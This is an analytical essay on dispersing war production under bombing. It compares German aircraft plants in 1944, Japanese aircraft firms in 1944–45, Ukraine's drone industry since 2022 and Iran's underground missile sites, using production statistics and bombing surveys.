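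By September Iran was making missiles underground again, at Khojir and elsewhere, according to a Wall Street Journal report that iNews24 summarised. But output was below its pre-war level. Air strikes had damaged liquid-propellant plants and the industrial mixers used for solid fuel, and a naval blockade made it hard to import parts and raw materials. Iran was assembling missiles from stocks of finished parts, which Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, thought might be enough for hundreds or even thousands more. As at Goldfisch, the attackers did the most harm by hitting things the underground sites depended on, although stockpiled parts can hide the damage for some time.

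Estimates of how many ballistic missiles Iran was making before the June 2025 attack differ so much that it is hard to say how far output has fallen. Parkin (2025), in *Always Be Casting*, contrasts an American estimate of 50 a month with an Israeli one of about 240, which assumed that Iran would complete a new plant.

Some strikes did damage underground structures. *Las imágenes satelitales que muestran obras de construcción cerca de las bases* (Sardarizadeh, Garman and Murphy, 2026) reports, based on satellite images from November 2026, that Iran had repaired a damaged underground bunker at the Parchin military complex and reinforced it with concrete. Ynet reported in October that an attack in March had destroyed structures above and below ground at a nuclear site, which Iran was also repairing. It is unclear whether the strikes blocked the entrances of the underground missile plants or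 cut off their power.

Iran has been rebuilding quickly. The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026) described work on underground bases and production plants as early as July. In November, analysts saw what looked like a new tunnel entrance at Karaj, near Tehran, and major digging near Shahroud, in the north. Lamson thinks Iran may be digging at Shahroud to move missile production underground after repeated attacks on the surface site.

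That month *Inside Iran's new underground missile city* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, listed ventilation, power, waste and the safe handling of explosives as the main difficulties of making rocket motors underground. German managers had also had trouble with ventilation and power, but an explosion in a tunnel full of rocket fuel could do more damage than anything that happened at Goldfisch. Iran has kept digging, which suggests that its commanders still think the protection is worth that risk.

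## What dispersal costs and where it breaks down

German aircraft firms kept producing after they dispersed their plants in 1944, but each aircraft then took more people, tools and transport. The US Strategic Bombing Survey thought the bombing would have been justified even if it had only forced the industry to disperse. That is a strong claim, given that dispersal helped fighter output keep rising, and much of the evidence for it comes from German managers who were explaining their own failures.

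### More people for each aircraft

Frydag, the head of the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20 per cent more workers. Most of the extra workers moved materials, inspected parts, kept track of production or chased late deliveries rather than building anything. Frydag also thought that the share of such indirect workers rose from a little over 40 per cent to a little over 50, which is roughly consistent with his first estimate. For example, if 60 people who build aircraft need 40 support workers before a move and 60 after it, the indirect share rises from 40 to 50 per cent and the workforce grows from 100 to 120.

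The industry's own records suggest a larger increase. In October 1944 the main plants and their branches employed 154,336 direct workers and 202,025 indirect ones, so the indirect share was almost 57 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the firms needed almost 40 per cent more workers than before. *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing* (Gallant, 2018) puts the increase as high as 50 per cent, citing the historian Daniel Uziel. Some of the growth probably had other causes, such as the arrival of untrained workers who needed more supervision.

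Managers were harder to find than labourers. By the end of the war, the 27 main aircraft plants had become about 300 sites, or about 11 per plant, and every site needed someone who could run it. Meanwhile, the army was drafting experienced staff.

Production runs also became shorter, which Milch thought explained much of the industry's inefficiency. Workers get faster with practice, and dividing an order between two sites gives the workers at each site half as much. The director of the Mittelwerk rocket plant estimated that the hundredth V-2 would take 17,000 hours of work and the thousandth 7,500, so each doubling of the total built would cut the hours per rocket by about 22 per cent. If two plants had each built 500 rockets, the last one from each would have needed about 9,600 hours instead of 7,500. The loss was probably smaller for the Me 109, because its makers already had years of practice.

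According to the Survey, output fell behind schedule in the second half of 1944 partly because there were too few toolmakers, who also had to replace what bombs had damaged. The firms tried to get more of them back from the armed forces but failed. Each branch also had to keep its own stock of materials, so the same output tied up more metal.

Design changes became very slow, because a company had to alter tools and instructions at many places at once. Firms avoided some of this trouble by having each plant concentrate on one variant of an aircraft. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel still thought Saur had taken dispersal much too far.

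Moving factories interrupted production. Junkers lost three months of engine production by moving to Nordhausen, and it also spent about 50 million marks on dispersal. Another firm's move from Hamburg to Marburg left the aircraft industry with a critical shortage, lasting several months, of the mechanisms that turn a stopped propeller's blades edge-on to the wind.

The widening gap between American and German efficiency in aircraft production is a poor measure of the loss from dispersal. After adjusting for the size and number of aircraft, the Survey found American production 20 to 40 per cent more efficient than German production from 1941 to 1943, and about 110 per cent more efficient in 1944. This seems to show a much larger loss, but most of the change came from American efficiency, which almost doubled in 1944.

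### Worse aircraft

Dispersal also made it harder to build aircraft well. Official inspectors could not cover several times as many plants, so they let the companies' own inspectors approve most of the work. Saur ordered an end to this, but it continued because nobody else was available. Some branches started with untested tools, or with furnaces that did not harden aluminium parts properly. Gaps between the metal sheets on the wings increased drag, and Frydag's committee sent American wing panels round the factories as examples of better work. Göring told his interrogators that even landing-gear wheels did not always match.

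Gallant argues that poor quality contributed to the German air force's failure and that Germany had a fleet of unusable aircraft by 1945. But the Survey found no conclusive evidence that bad workmanship had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10 per cent. If performance here means speed, a 400-mph fighter would have lost 20 to 40 mph, which matters in combat but does not make an aircraft unusable. Early results from tests in England in 1945 suggested that quality had held up to the end. One senior American officer said that, apart from their short range, he would have been willing to swap fighters with the Germans.

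Gallant's conclusion is too strong. Göring, whom Gallant quotes on the effects of dispersal, was defending his own record. Pilots who complained of "backyard" aircraft may have been covering for their own poor training. The tests don't settle the question either, because they could not include aircraft that crashed on their delivery flights. The Survey's analysts were inconsistent, writing in one place that German aircraft had tended to get worse and in another that the main fighters had not declined at all.

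Shortages, not dispersal, caused some of the worst practices. A lack of fuel cut each engine's final test run from two hours to half an hour. A lack of ammunition ended the test firing of guns, so factories attached a tag warning pilots to be careful with their first shots.

### The estimate of 18,000 lost aircraft

The Survey estimated that bombing reduced German production by about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany reported building 53,000. It attributed about half of this loss to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. By this estimate, dispersal reduced production by about 9,000 aircraft, about an eighth of what Germany had planned to build.

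The analysts calculated the total by joining parts of successive official programmes into a single curve of planned output and subtracting the aircraft that the factories had built. The difference was 18,492 aircraft, including 11,662 single-engine fighters. They attributed all of it to the direct and indirect effects of bombing. Frydag had told them that the industry could have met the plans without the bombing, but his committee had helped to draw up those plans.

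The result depends heavily on which plan the analysts compared output with. Output of single-engine fighters in July 1944 was 700 below the programme of October 1943, but only 306 below the programme as Hitler cut it back that December. The gap between plans and output was widest after the summer of 1944, and the same analysts called the official programmes of that period "fantasy".

A deeper problem is that Germany raised its fighter targets because of the bombing. Without the raids it would probably have planned fewer fighters, so the plans cannot show what it would have built if its factories had not been bombed. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a chapter of the American official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, has the same weakness because it also compares planned with actual output to show how much the raids of early 1944 achieved.

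The equal division between bombing and dispersal is even less certain. The Survey called it the best possible estimate, but also wrote that nobody could determine how much each form of attack had contributed. Engine makers had very different experiences. BMW lost about 400 engines to a raid in March 1943 and 200 to another that December, but several thousand to its later moves. A Junkers licensee at Taucha, near Leipzig, lost about 800 engines to a raid in July 1944, and dispersal helped it regain its previous peak by November.

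The Survey also concluded that Germany would have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed. This too is a guess, but the lorry industry is a useful comparison because three plants made most of Germany's lorries. A single raid in August 1944 knocked out the Opel works at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and attacks in the next two months knocked out Daimler-Benz's lorry production. By December, according to the Survey, lorry output was about 35 per cent of its average for the first half of the year. Aircraft output that month was 3,155, 12 per cent above its first-half average.

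The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of dispersal, because aircraft had a higher priority than lorries and American bombers dropped only about 350 tons on the aircraft industry in December. Still, the big lorry plants show how much an attacker could achieve against an industry that stayed where it was.

### Thirty sites and one railway

Splitting a plant among many sites makes it unlikely that one raid will stop production, but it also makes it more likely that some part will be missing on any given day. Suppose that final assembly needs parts from 30 sites, that each day's delivery from a site has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, and that delays at different sites are independent. The chance that everything arrives on time is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent. Even though each site is fairly reliable, assembly must wait for a part or draw on its stock on almost four days out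 of five.

A second, independent source for each part greatly raises the chance that all 30 parts arrive. A part is then missing only if both suppliers are late, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The probability that all 30 arrive is 0.9975 to the power of 30, or about 93 per cent. German planners were therefore right to want at least two sources for every part. For the V-2 they wanted three sources for each part made outside the main plant, any two of which could meet the whole demand.

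The 93 per cent figure holds only if the suppliers fail independently. If they all send their parts along one railway into the assembly town and bombers cut it, no full set of parts arrives, however many suppliers there are. If the line is open on half the days, a full set arrives on about 46 per cent of all days.

Widespread delays can do almost as much harm as a complete break. The table shows what happens as each supplier becomes less reliable, even if the delays remain independent.

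| Probability that each delivery is on time | All 30 parts arrive, one source each | All 30 parts arrive, two sources each |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 93% |
| 90% | 4% | 74% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 29% |

The example leaves out stocks. An assembly plant with a week's supply of wings can keep working through a two-day delay, and German firms built up such reserves before they moved. But once the reserve runs out, the plant depends on the next delivery again. Two suppliers of the same wing may share a power station as well as a railway, and both need their jigs checked against a master that travels by rail.

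### Schweinfurt

American planners looked for a part made in only a few places and chose ball bearings, which let shafts turn with little friction. Plants around Schweinfurt, in northern Bavaria, made about half of Germany's supply. After the raid of 17 August 1943, Schweinfurt's September output fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level, according to the Survey. If the other plants had kept up their usual production, Germany would still have had about two-thirds of its previous supply.

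The bombers returned on 14 October and badly damaged the plants again. Göring called a meeting the next morning, and an official named Kessler took charge of the emergency with a letter from Hitler granting him full powers. Under him, the authorities first confiscated all the bearings held by manufacturers, dealers and large users. They found far more than they had expected and handed them out as firms needed them.

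Aircraft designers also reduced demand for bearings. Bearing makers had persuaded them to use more than their aircraft needed, and the designers now removed up to 80 per cent of those in airframes, though almost none from engines. Plants that the bombers had not hit increased their output. At Schweinfurt the raids had destroyed few machine tools, so managers could move the rest to new sites under a dispersal plan from the year before. The aircraft industry never ran critically short of bearings.

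The Survey's aircraft analysts thought bearing production was almost back to normal within three months, but its overall summary puts full recovery in the autumn of 1944. Further raids in 1944 may explain the difference.

The raids failed partly because heavy losses then kept the bombers away from Schweinfurt for four months, so they don't prove that Germany could have managed for a year without its main source of bearings. They do show that a part with few makers becomes a bottleneck only if the attacker can keep supplies down for longer than stocks and redesign can cover.

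Other shortages lasted longer. A successful raid on Darmstadt left the industry short of Plexiglas, the transparent plastic used for cockpit covers, during the first half of 1944. Despite dispersal, one firm in Karlsruhe remained the only final producer of the armoured hose that all German aircraft used.

### When the railways failed

Germany could redesign an aircraft to use fewer bearings, but it had no substitute for its railways. Rivers and canals carried between 21 and 26 per cent of freight, and commercial road transport less than 3 per cent.

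In September and October 1944 Allied aircraft attacked bridges, tracks, moving trains and marshalling yards (where wagons were sorted into trains) across western Germany. On 23 September they cut the Dortmund-Ems and Mittelland canals, which linked the Ruhr coalfield with the north coast and central Germany. By mid-October the Rhine was closed too, after a bomb at Cologne set off a demolition charge the Germans had placed on a bridge.

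Mierzejewski (2007), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, explains the effect by German industry's extraordinary dependence on regular coal deliveries by rail and water. The railway was central to the finely balanced system Speer had created for making and distributing arms. Mierzejewski adds that Allied strategists did not see this until late 1944, when the efforts of Sir Arthur Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, brought about the change.

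The Survey's figures fit this explanation. At the start of 1944 the railway's Essen division, where most of the Ruhr's coal traffic started, provided 21,400 coal wagons a day. After the September raids it provided about 12,000, mostly for use within the Ruhr, and by January only 9,000. In February almost no coal left the district. The railway seized coal for its own locomotives, but its stock still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in parts of southern Germany stood idle without fuel, so even undamaged track was of limited use.

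Manufactured parts were among the first goods to stop moving by rail. Coal was affected later because it could travel in whole trains from the mines to a large user, while a wagon of tail assemblies usually travelled with other goods and staff had to sort it in a marshalling yard. Dispersal had greatly increased the traffic in parts. The master jigs also stopped circulating. A plant could lose much of its output even if it was never bombed. Nobody attacked the Ford lorry works at Cologne, but its output fell sharply after raids destroyed its suppliers and hit its power supply.

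Stocks hid some of the damage for several weeks. By the end of October weekly freight loadings were more than a fifth below their August level, but total industrial output held up fairly well through November. By the week before Christmas loadings were down by almost 40 per cent, and production was falling in nearly every industry. Tank production was an exception. It reached a wartime peak of 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles in December and remained fairly high through February. An industry with good reserves and priority for transport could evidently last longer than the others.

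Aircraft output fell more gradually than freight traffic, from 4,007 in July to 3,155 in December. The Survey's overall summary says a petrol shortage virtually ended production of everything except jets in January 1945, but its aircraft analysts give a total of 3,179 for that month. The analysts' monthly figures are more detailed and probably more reliable, so the final collapse probably came later. Assembly plants could no longer get engines and subassemblies, and finished fighters needed scarce fuel for test and delivery flights. Allied armies were also overrunning the country by then, so disruption of the railways cannot explain the whole collapse.

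The Survey concluded that dispersal eventually defeated its own purpose because it depended entirely on transport. This is a little unfair, because the scattered plants produced more aircraft in the summer of 1944 than the large ones ever had, and a large plant would also have stopped without coal, metal and engines from elsewhere. But the large plant would have needed fewer deliveries to finish each aircraft, and could probably have kept going longer on the parts it had on site.

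## Dispersing too late: Japan in 1944–45

Japan began dispersing its aircraft factories in earnest in the last weeks of 1944, about nine months after Germany. German firms had doubled their fighter output while they moved, but Japanese aircraft output fell by more than half. Japanese firms moved in a greater hurry and had less spare capacity. They were also running out of metal before the first heavy raids, so the moves were not the only cause of the fall.

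### Two cities and their workshops

Mitsubishi and Nakajima were the two largest of Japan's 13 aircraft makers. Mitsubishi had separate airframe and engine works in Nagoya, and Nakajima's Musashi engine plant was in Tokyo. American planners put Musashi first on their target list and the Mitsubishi engine works second, according to *The All-Out B-29 Attack*, a chapter of the American official history of the air war.

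*Supplier Networks and Aircraft Production in Wartime Japan* (Okazaki, 2008) uses papers that Mitsubishi's staff prepared for American investigators just after the war. Mitsubishi's airframe works grew from 7,155 manual workers in 1936 to 92,244 in 1944. In 1943 it built 3,864 aircraft, 23 per cent of the national total. Some of its new production lines stood on land dredged from the harbour (Old Tokyo, *Nagoya Aircraft Works, Mitsubishi Aircraft Co., Nagoya, c. 1925*), and such ground is dangerous in an earthquake.

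Mitsubishi contracted out 32 per cent of its aircraft work, and Nakajima 43 per cent. The department that built army aircraft at Nagoya listed 83 suppliers of "special parts", such as bearings, springs and electrical equipment, and 115 suppliers of simpler machined parts. Many of the special parts came from large firms, and more of the suppliers were in Tokyo than anywhere else. Small and medium-sized firms made most of the simpler parts, largely in the prefecture around Nagoya.

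Tokyo also relied on small producers. Plants with fewer than 250 workers accounted for half of the city's industrial output, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). This was a kind of dispersal, since no single bomb could stop them all. But many workshops stood close together in districts that burned easily, so one large fire could destroy a large number of them.

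### Short of metal before the raids

Japan built about 700 aircraft a month in the summer of 1942 and more than 2,500 a month at its peak in 1944. The month of the peak varies by source. The Survey gives 2,572 aircraft in September, while a later article by Okazaki gives 2,541 in May. The Evening Post's *Plane Production* (1945) reports a Tokyo radio figure, broadcast after the surrender, of 2,857 in June. All three peaks came before the first raids from the Mariana Islands in November, so those raids did not start the decline.

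The blockade is a better explanation. In 1941 Japan made 90 per cent of its aluminium from bauxite shipped from the Dutch East Indies. From 1943 American submarines and aircraft sank cargo ships much faster than Japan could replace them. Bauxite imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third, and only 3,000 tons were in stock. Engine makers also ran short of special steels containing cobalt, nickel and chromium, and their output began to fall in mid-1944.

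At Mitsubishi's Nagoya airframe works, deliveries of special parts for army aircraft began to decline after April. The works built 1,860 army aircraft in 1943 and 1,210 in 1944. Its output of navy aircraft rose by a fifth over the same period, so the shortages did not affect every production line equally.

### Four months' warning

American forces captured Saipan, in the Marianas, in July 1944, which brought Japan's main cities within range of the B-29 bomber. The Survey found that well-informed Japanese officials knew what bombing had done to Germany and expected the same at home. The first bomber base was not ready until late November, so the aircraft firms had about four months to move.

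They made little use of that time. According to the Survey, the firms did not move earlier because the armed forces constantly demanded more aircraft, and a factory would have delivered fewer while it was moving.

Lieutenant General Okada Tasuku, who ran the munitions ministry's office for the Nagoya region, insisted on the radio on 14 December that it had been right to put aircraft production before dispersal. He was speaking the day after a heavy raid on the Mitsubishi engine works. He said that much of the works had already moved, but conceded that one might wish more of it had. The broadcast was meant to reassure the public, so this concession is better evidence than his defence of the policy. Tsuchida (2016), in *Tonankai and Mikawa Earthquakes in the Final Stage of WW II*, quotes the broadcast from the office's own bulletin.

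### Nagoya in December 1944

On the afternoon of 7 December an earthquake of magnitude 7.9 struck off the coast south-west of Nagoya and killed 1,223 people. It did the most damage to aircraft factories in old spinning mills. The mills were unreinforced brick buildings on soft ground, and the firms had removed inner walls and pillars to make more room.

Mitsubishi's Dotoku plant collapsed and killed 64 people, including mobilised students and Korean girls. At Nakajima's works in Handa, south of the city, 153 people died, 96 of them students. The firm had built narrow, staggered entrances there to hide the parts it was making from outsiders, and these kept workers from getting out.

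Dotoku was the only plant making one of the army's reconnaissance aircraft. Field Marshal Hata Shunroku visited the ruins on 23 December and wrote in his diary that the plant would make just two aircraft in January and would not reach 60 a month until April or later.

By then B-29s had attacked the Mitsubishi engine works on 13 December and the airframe works on 18 December. The two raids killed 664 people in the city. Mitsubishi scattered the airframe works over at least six prefectures and divided its management among four new organisations. The munitions minister had already authorised Okada's office to take over schools and other public buildings and to move machines, workers and materials between factories.

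The table gives Okazaki's yearly figures for the airframe works, with monthly averages calculated from them.

| Year | Aircraft ordered | Aircraft built | Built per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2,038 | 1,697 | 141 |
| 1942 | 3,287 | 2,514 | 210 |
| 1943 | 3,656 | 3,864 | 322 |
| 1944 | 10,259 | 3,628 | 302 |
| 1945, to mid-August | 1,450 | 563 | about 75 |

Okazaki reports that army aircraft production at the works dropped sharply in December, began to recover in February, grew faster in May and June, and fell again in July. The new sites were apparently starting to work after about five months. But the recovery was from a very low level, since the works built only 282 army aircraft in all of 1945.

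The engine works did worse. On the night of 24 March, 251 bombers dropped 1,533 tons of bombs on Nagoya, but only 60 tons fell in the factory area. The works still made only 129 engines that month, which *The All-Out B-29 Attack* attributes to dispersal. On 7 April the bombers finally hit the works squarely, and Japanese officials later said the raid had destroyed 90 per cent of its facilities. It made 15 engines in April and 44 in the rest of the war. If these figures include the new sites, the machines moved out before the raid were producing almost nothing.

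At Musashi, Nakajima's managers gave up on repairs and concentrated on getting the machine tools out. The plant made 425 engines in March and none after the April raids. In June and July, American bombers wrecked several buildings that firms had already emptied, including Kawasaki's plant at Akashi and a Sumitomo propeller factory.

These firms had saved their machines but often had nowhere to run them. According to the Survey, the tunnels, scattered buildings, access roads, railway spurs and power connections were not ready when the moves began. Firms started new underground and dispersed plants in the spring of 1945, and many were still unfinished in July. The armed forces had much more success dispersing their stores, which didn't need electricity or a steady supply of parts as factories did. Some 97 per cent of their guns, shells and other supplies were safe in dispersed or underground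 depots.

### Sorting out the causes

The Survey estimated how much capacity each industry had lost to bomb damage and dispersal, and how much it was producing in July 1945. Comparing the two helps to distinguish industries that lacked working plants from those that lacked materials.

| Industry | Capacity lost | Output in July 1945, as share of 1944 peak | Main limit, according to the Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
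| Airframes | 60% | 40% | Disruption from dispersal, then bomb damage |
| Aircraft engines | 75% | 25% | Special steels, bomb damage and unfinished new plants |
| Shipbuilding | 15% | 25% | Steel |
| Aluminium | 35% | 9% | Bauxite |

The capacity figure for aluminium covers all light metals. Shipyards kept 85 per cent of their capacity but built only a quarter as much as before, so the blockade must explain most of their decline. Airframe and engine output had fallen by about as much as capacity, which suggests that aircraft firms were using nearly all the plant they had left. The true match may be less close, because the analysts rounded the figures and may have judged capacity partly from output.

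For the aircraft industry, the Survey's specialists judged that dismantling, moving and setting up production lines again had reduced output more than direct attack had. The bombing record supports this judgement for the first months. Before 9 March the B-29s dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs on Japan, and less than a tenth landed in the target areas. The judgement is less convincing for the spring, when direct hits stopped production at several plants. In either case, bombing caused both losses, because firms moved in response to the raids.

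On the night of 9 March 1945 American bombers burned 15 square miles of Tokyo, and by August they had destroyed about 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities. The fire raids also destroyed the workshops that supplied radio and radar factories with parts, and nearly a third of Japan's urban population lost their homes.

The share of working hours lost to absence, sickness, air-raid alerts and enforced idleness rose from 20 per cent in 1944 to more than 40 per cent in July 1945. If the number of workers had stayed the same, that would mean at least a quarter fewer hours worked. But some workers were idle because they had no materials, so the lost hours were partly a result of falling production.

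The evidence about labour also conflicts. Mitsubishi's report on its army airframes said the works never got all the workers it asked for, but had more than it could use because parts were short. At the engine works, Lieutenant General Endo Saburo, who was in charge of aircraft production, found output falling two days after the earthquake and blamed the army's conscription of 4,000 employees. Both accounts may be right, since engines needed more skilled machinists and the airframe works mainly lacked parts. The Survey likewise thought the loss of skilled men to the forces mattered more than the total number of workers.

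Investigators also compared production at plants with more than 50 employees in 39 cities. By July 1945, plants with bomb damage were producing 27 per cent of their 1944 peak and undamaged plants 54 per cent. The average for all plants was 35 per cent. The Survey took the difference between 54 and 35 as a conservative measure of the output lost to air attack, because the raids had also reduced output at undamaged plants by causing supply failures and absenteeism. This is a reasonable rough guide, but bombers chose their targets, and if the plants they damaged were also the ones most dependent on imported metal, some of the difference came from the blockade.

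The Survey also estimated that the blockade alone would have reduced war production to between 50 and 60 per cent of its peak by August 1945. The losses from blockade and bombing can't be added together, because many of the refineries that the bombers burned had no oil, and many of the steel mills had little ore or coke.

Okazaki puts more weight on the suppliers. The earlier study found that special parts limited army airframe production at Nagoya until late 1944, when a collapse in deliveries of simple machined parts became the main limit. In the later article, Okazaki divides the data at mid-1942 instead and finds that machined parts were already the significant factor from then on, so the date of the change evidently depends on the method. Both versions attribute the final collapse to the loss of small suppliers around Nagoya in the earthquake and the raids. Some of the causation may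 run the other way, because a ruined assembly shop would have taken fewer parts even if every supplier had been working.

Historians also disagree about how well this network worked before the bombing. Hirofumi Ueda described relations between aircraft makers and their suppliers as unstable and disorderly. Okazaki replied that only 15 of the 115 suppliers of machined parts dropped off Mitsubishi's list before 1945. This is good evidence of stability in one department of one company, though a supplier could stay on the list and still deliver late.

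### Why Germany did better

German officials had a dispersal plan for the aircraft industry from 1942, and its factories had been through smaller raids before Big Week. Japanese firms had to find sites and move during the raids. Germany also had plenty of spare industrial capacity, while the Survey found little in Japan's young industries, and few people with enough industrial experience to improvise.

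Machine tools probably also survived better in Germany than in Japan. The raids of early 1944 damaged German factory buildings far more than the machines inside them. There are no comparable national figures for Japan, but on 22 June 1945 bombers destroyed 135 of 235 machine tools at Mitsubishi's Mizushima plant and every one at Kawanishi's plant in Himeji. By then American crews were using heavier bombs and dropping them more densely.

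The contrast is less clear in transport. Germany's railways worked well enough for dispersed production until the autumn of 1944. Japan's main lines were still in reasonably good order at the surrender, and American bombers had only just begun to attack them. But the railways had to carry coal that used to go by sea, and the country had few good roads or lorries and little petrol. Fire raids had also wrecked local transport within and between cities, so a workshop near a working main line might be unable to get its parts to the station.

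Japan could have moved its factories in the summer of 1944, which would probably have saved many of the engines it lost that winter. But it could not have kept up its 1944 output for long. The Survey calculated that if airframe plants had produced more than they did in July 1945, they would have used up the remaining aluminium. Extra airframes would also have been of limited use, because at the surrender Japan had more than 9,000 aircraft ready for suicide attacks and too little fuel to train pilots properly.

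## Making drones and arms under missile attack: Ukraine since 2022

Like the Japanese aircraft firms, Ukrainian arms makers had to reorganise when they were already under attack, but they did far better. By the start of 2024 Ukraine was making more weapons than before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2024), an American research group, and output has grown enormously since. Much of the growth came from small drones, which are much easier to make in scattered workshops than fighter planes were. Foreign money and Russia's limited arsenal also helped, so dispersal doesn't fully explain Ukraine's success.

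### The Soviet-era plants

Ukraine inherited very large arms works from the Soviet Union, and Russia knew where they were. *Ukraine's Arms Industry Survives Russian Onslaught to Hit Back*, a press report from early in the war, cites a count by Ukroboronprom, the state arms company, of more than 150 missiles aimed at its facilities. The company said the missiles had destroyed several facilities. It also said that Ukraine's domestic intelligence agency had arrested an employee on suspicion of giving away the location of an armoured-vehicle factory, which Russian forces then shelled.

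The best-known target is Pivdenmash in Dnipro, which built Soviet intercontinental missiles and once employed more than 50,000 people. In the Irish Times' *Ukrainian arms behemoth crumbles as drone makers rise to wartime challenge* (2025), a man who had worked there since 1969 said that half of one building had been without a roof for a year and a half. People asked why they should rebuild it when the Russians would only bomb it again. But the plant had been declining since 1991 and probably had only a few thousand workers left, so Ukraine lost less production than the plant's size suggests.

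Some of Ukraine's old heavy industry kept going. Danylyuk and Watling (2025), in *Winning the Industrial War*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, say Ukraine lacked a well-developed mobilisation plan like Russia's but could draw on its Soviet legacy to rebuild capacity. One Soviet-era machine-tool maker now builds the Bohdana self-propelled howitzer. It makes several times as many guns a year as the French arms company KNDS, according to *Partnering with Ukraine* (2026).

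### Many small sites

Most newer firms avoid large buildings. In Business Insider's *Ukraine Splits up Weapons Making, Warns Europe Must Do the Same* (2026), Misha Rudominski, who runs the radio maker Himera, says many companies split production among "5, 10, 15 locations", often with only a few dozen people in each. Bigger sites are rare unless they are underground. Himera keeps its stock at a separate address so that no single site is worth a Russian attack. Frontline Robotics, which has more than 400 employees, says it can survive the loss of any site and has made its work as easy to move as possible.

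Firms split up their work in different ways. Ark Robotics makes different components at different sites, which leaves less for one missile to destroy. But like the dispersed German plants, such a firm needs a second source or a good reserve of every part to survive the loss of any site. The drone maker Trypillian told RBC-Ukraine in July 2026 that no single solution worked for everyone, and that companies put production lines in different cities, build underground, disguise their sites and move some of the work abroad.

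Much of the industry started out small, so unlike the German firms of 1944, it had no large plants to disperse. The number of new aircraft and drone companies rose from 41 in 2022 to 183 in 2024, according to OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a Polish study. In the first years the army was short of drones, so volunteers raised money for them and many people began assembling them in home workshops. The Oman Observer's *A peek into game-changing drone industry of Ukraine* describes some people working in kitchens and garages with parts ordered online and 3D-printed pieces. Chaklun, a drone maker in Dnipro, grew from five people in 2022 to well over 100.

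### How a small drone is made

The most common type is the FPV (first-person view) drone, which a pilot steers by live video, often straight into a target. To build one, a worker screws an electric motor to each arm of a carbon-fibre frame and wires the motors to speed controllers, which set how fast each motor turns. A flight controller, a circuit board with a small processor, keeps the drone steady and carries out the pilot's commands. The worker then adds a radio receiver, a camera, a video transmitter and a battery, loads the software and tests the drone.

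In a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues estimated how many of these parts come from Ukrainian makers. The figures are approximate because they rely on self-reported data from manufacturers in late 2025.

| Part | Ukrainian share | Main imports still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Control receivers and transmitters | 70% | Chips, circuit boards |
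| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | Circuit boards, processors, transistors |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Sensors, lenses |
| Motors | 12% | Magnets, bearings |

Drone parts are light, and workers can join them with screws, plugs and solder, without master jigs. A van can carry enough parts for hundreds of drones, and a new site needs little more than benches, hand tools and some trained people.

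An aircraft engine like the DB 605 needed precision machine tools and a test stand. A solid-fuel missile needs large industrial mixers for its propellant, which are hard to replace, as Iran found. Explosives come from chemical works, whose tanks, pipes and reactors have to operate together and stand well away from houses. Attack drones also depend on these works, because they need explosive charges. In October 2023, Ukraine's prime minister warned of worldwide shortages of ammunition and gunpowder.

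Losing one drone workshop also has little effect on Ukraine's total output. Fox News' *'A new kind of war'* describes a firm that makes about 1,000 drones a week, or about 52,000 a year. Even if Russia destroyed the whole firm, Ukraine would lose less than one per cent of the drones it expects to make in 2026.

### Seven million drones

The table gives the official count of drones of all types for 2023 to 2025. These figures come from a speech by deputy defence minister Serhiy Boev, which Euromaidan Press reported in *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The 2022 figure, from Savchii and colleagues, covers only FPV drones. The latest estimate for 2026 comes from Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

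| Year | Drones made |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Several thousand (FPV only) |
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | At least 4 million |
| 2026 | About 7 million (expected, as of November) |

A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, gives a higher estimate of 4.5 million drones a year by 2025, with a target of seven million for 2026, and credits the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's policy brief, Crebo-Redike's *Securing Ukraine’s Future in Europe*, gives the same target for 2026 but puts output in 2025 at between 2.5 and 4 million. The 4.5 million was the Ukrainian government's production target for 2025, as OODA Loop's *4.5 Million Drones Is A Lot Of Drones* reported at the time, and OSW still described it as an expectation that October. Someone apparently later mistook the target for a result. The seven million target came from the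 defence ministry, which repeated it in April 2026, according to Wall's *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026).

Estimates for 2026 also vary. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn expected five to six million drones. In June, President Volodymyr Zelensky forecast that Ukraine would make 10 million in 2026 (Kostenko 2026, *This Year Ukraine Will Make About 10 Million Drones*). In July, he said it was already making 10 million a year (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Savchii and colleagues cite an estimate that Ukrainian firms could make up to 10 million a year if they had the orders, so Zelensky's figure may be closer to capacity than to output.

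In October 2026 the defence ministry said its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Powers (2026) reports this under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the figure counts only deliveries to the agency. If national output had risen that much from four million, it would be heading for nearly 15 million, well above even Zelensky's figure, so the agency must be buying a larger share of the drones than before.

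All these totals come from Ukrainian officials or depend on their figures, and nobody outside Ukraine has counted the drones. A small quadcopter and a long-range strike drone also each count as one unit, so the totals exaggerate the growth of the arms industry, just as counts of small fighters did in Germany. But output has clearly grown several times over since 2023, because even the lowest estimate for 2025 is three times the 2023 figure.

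### What Russian strikes have done

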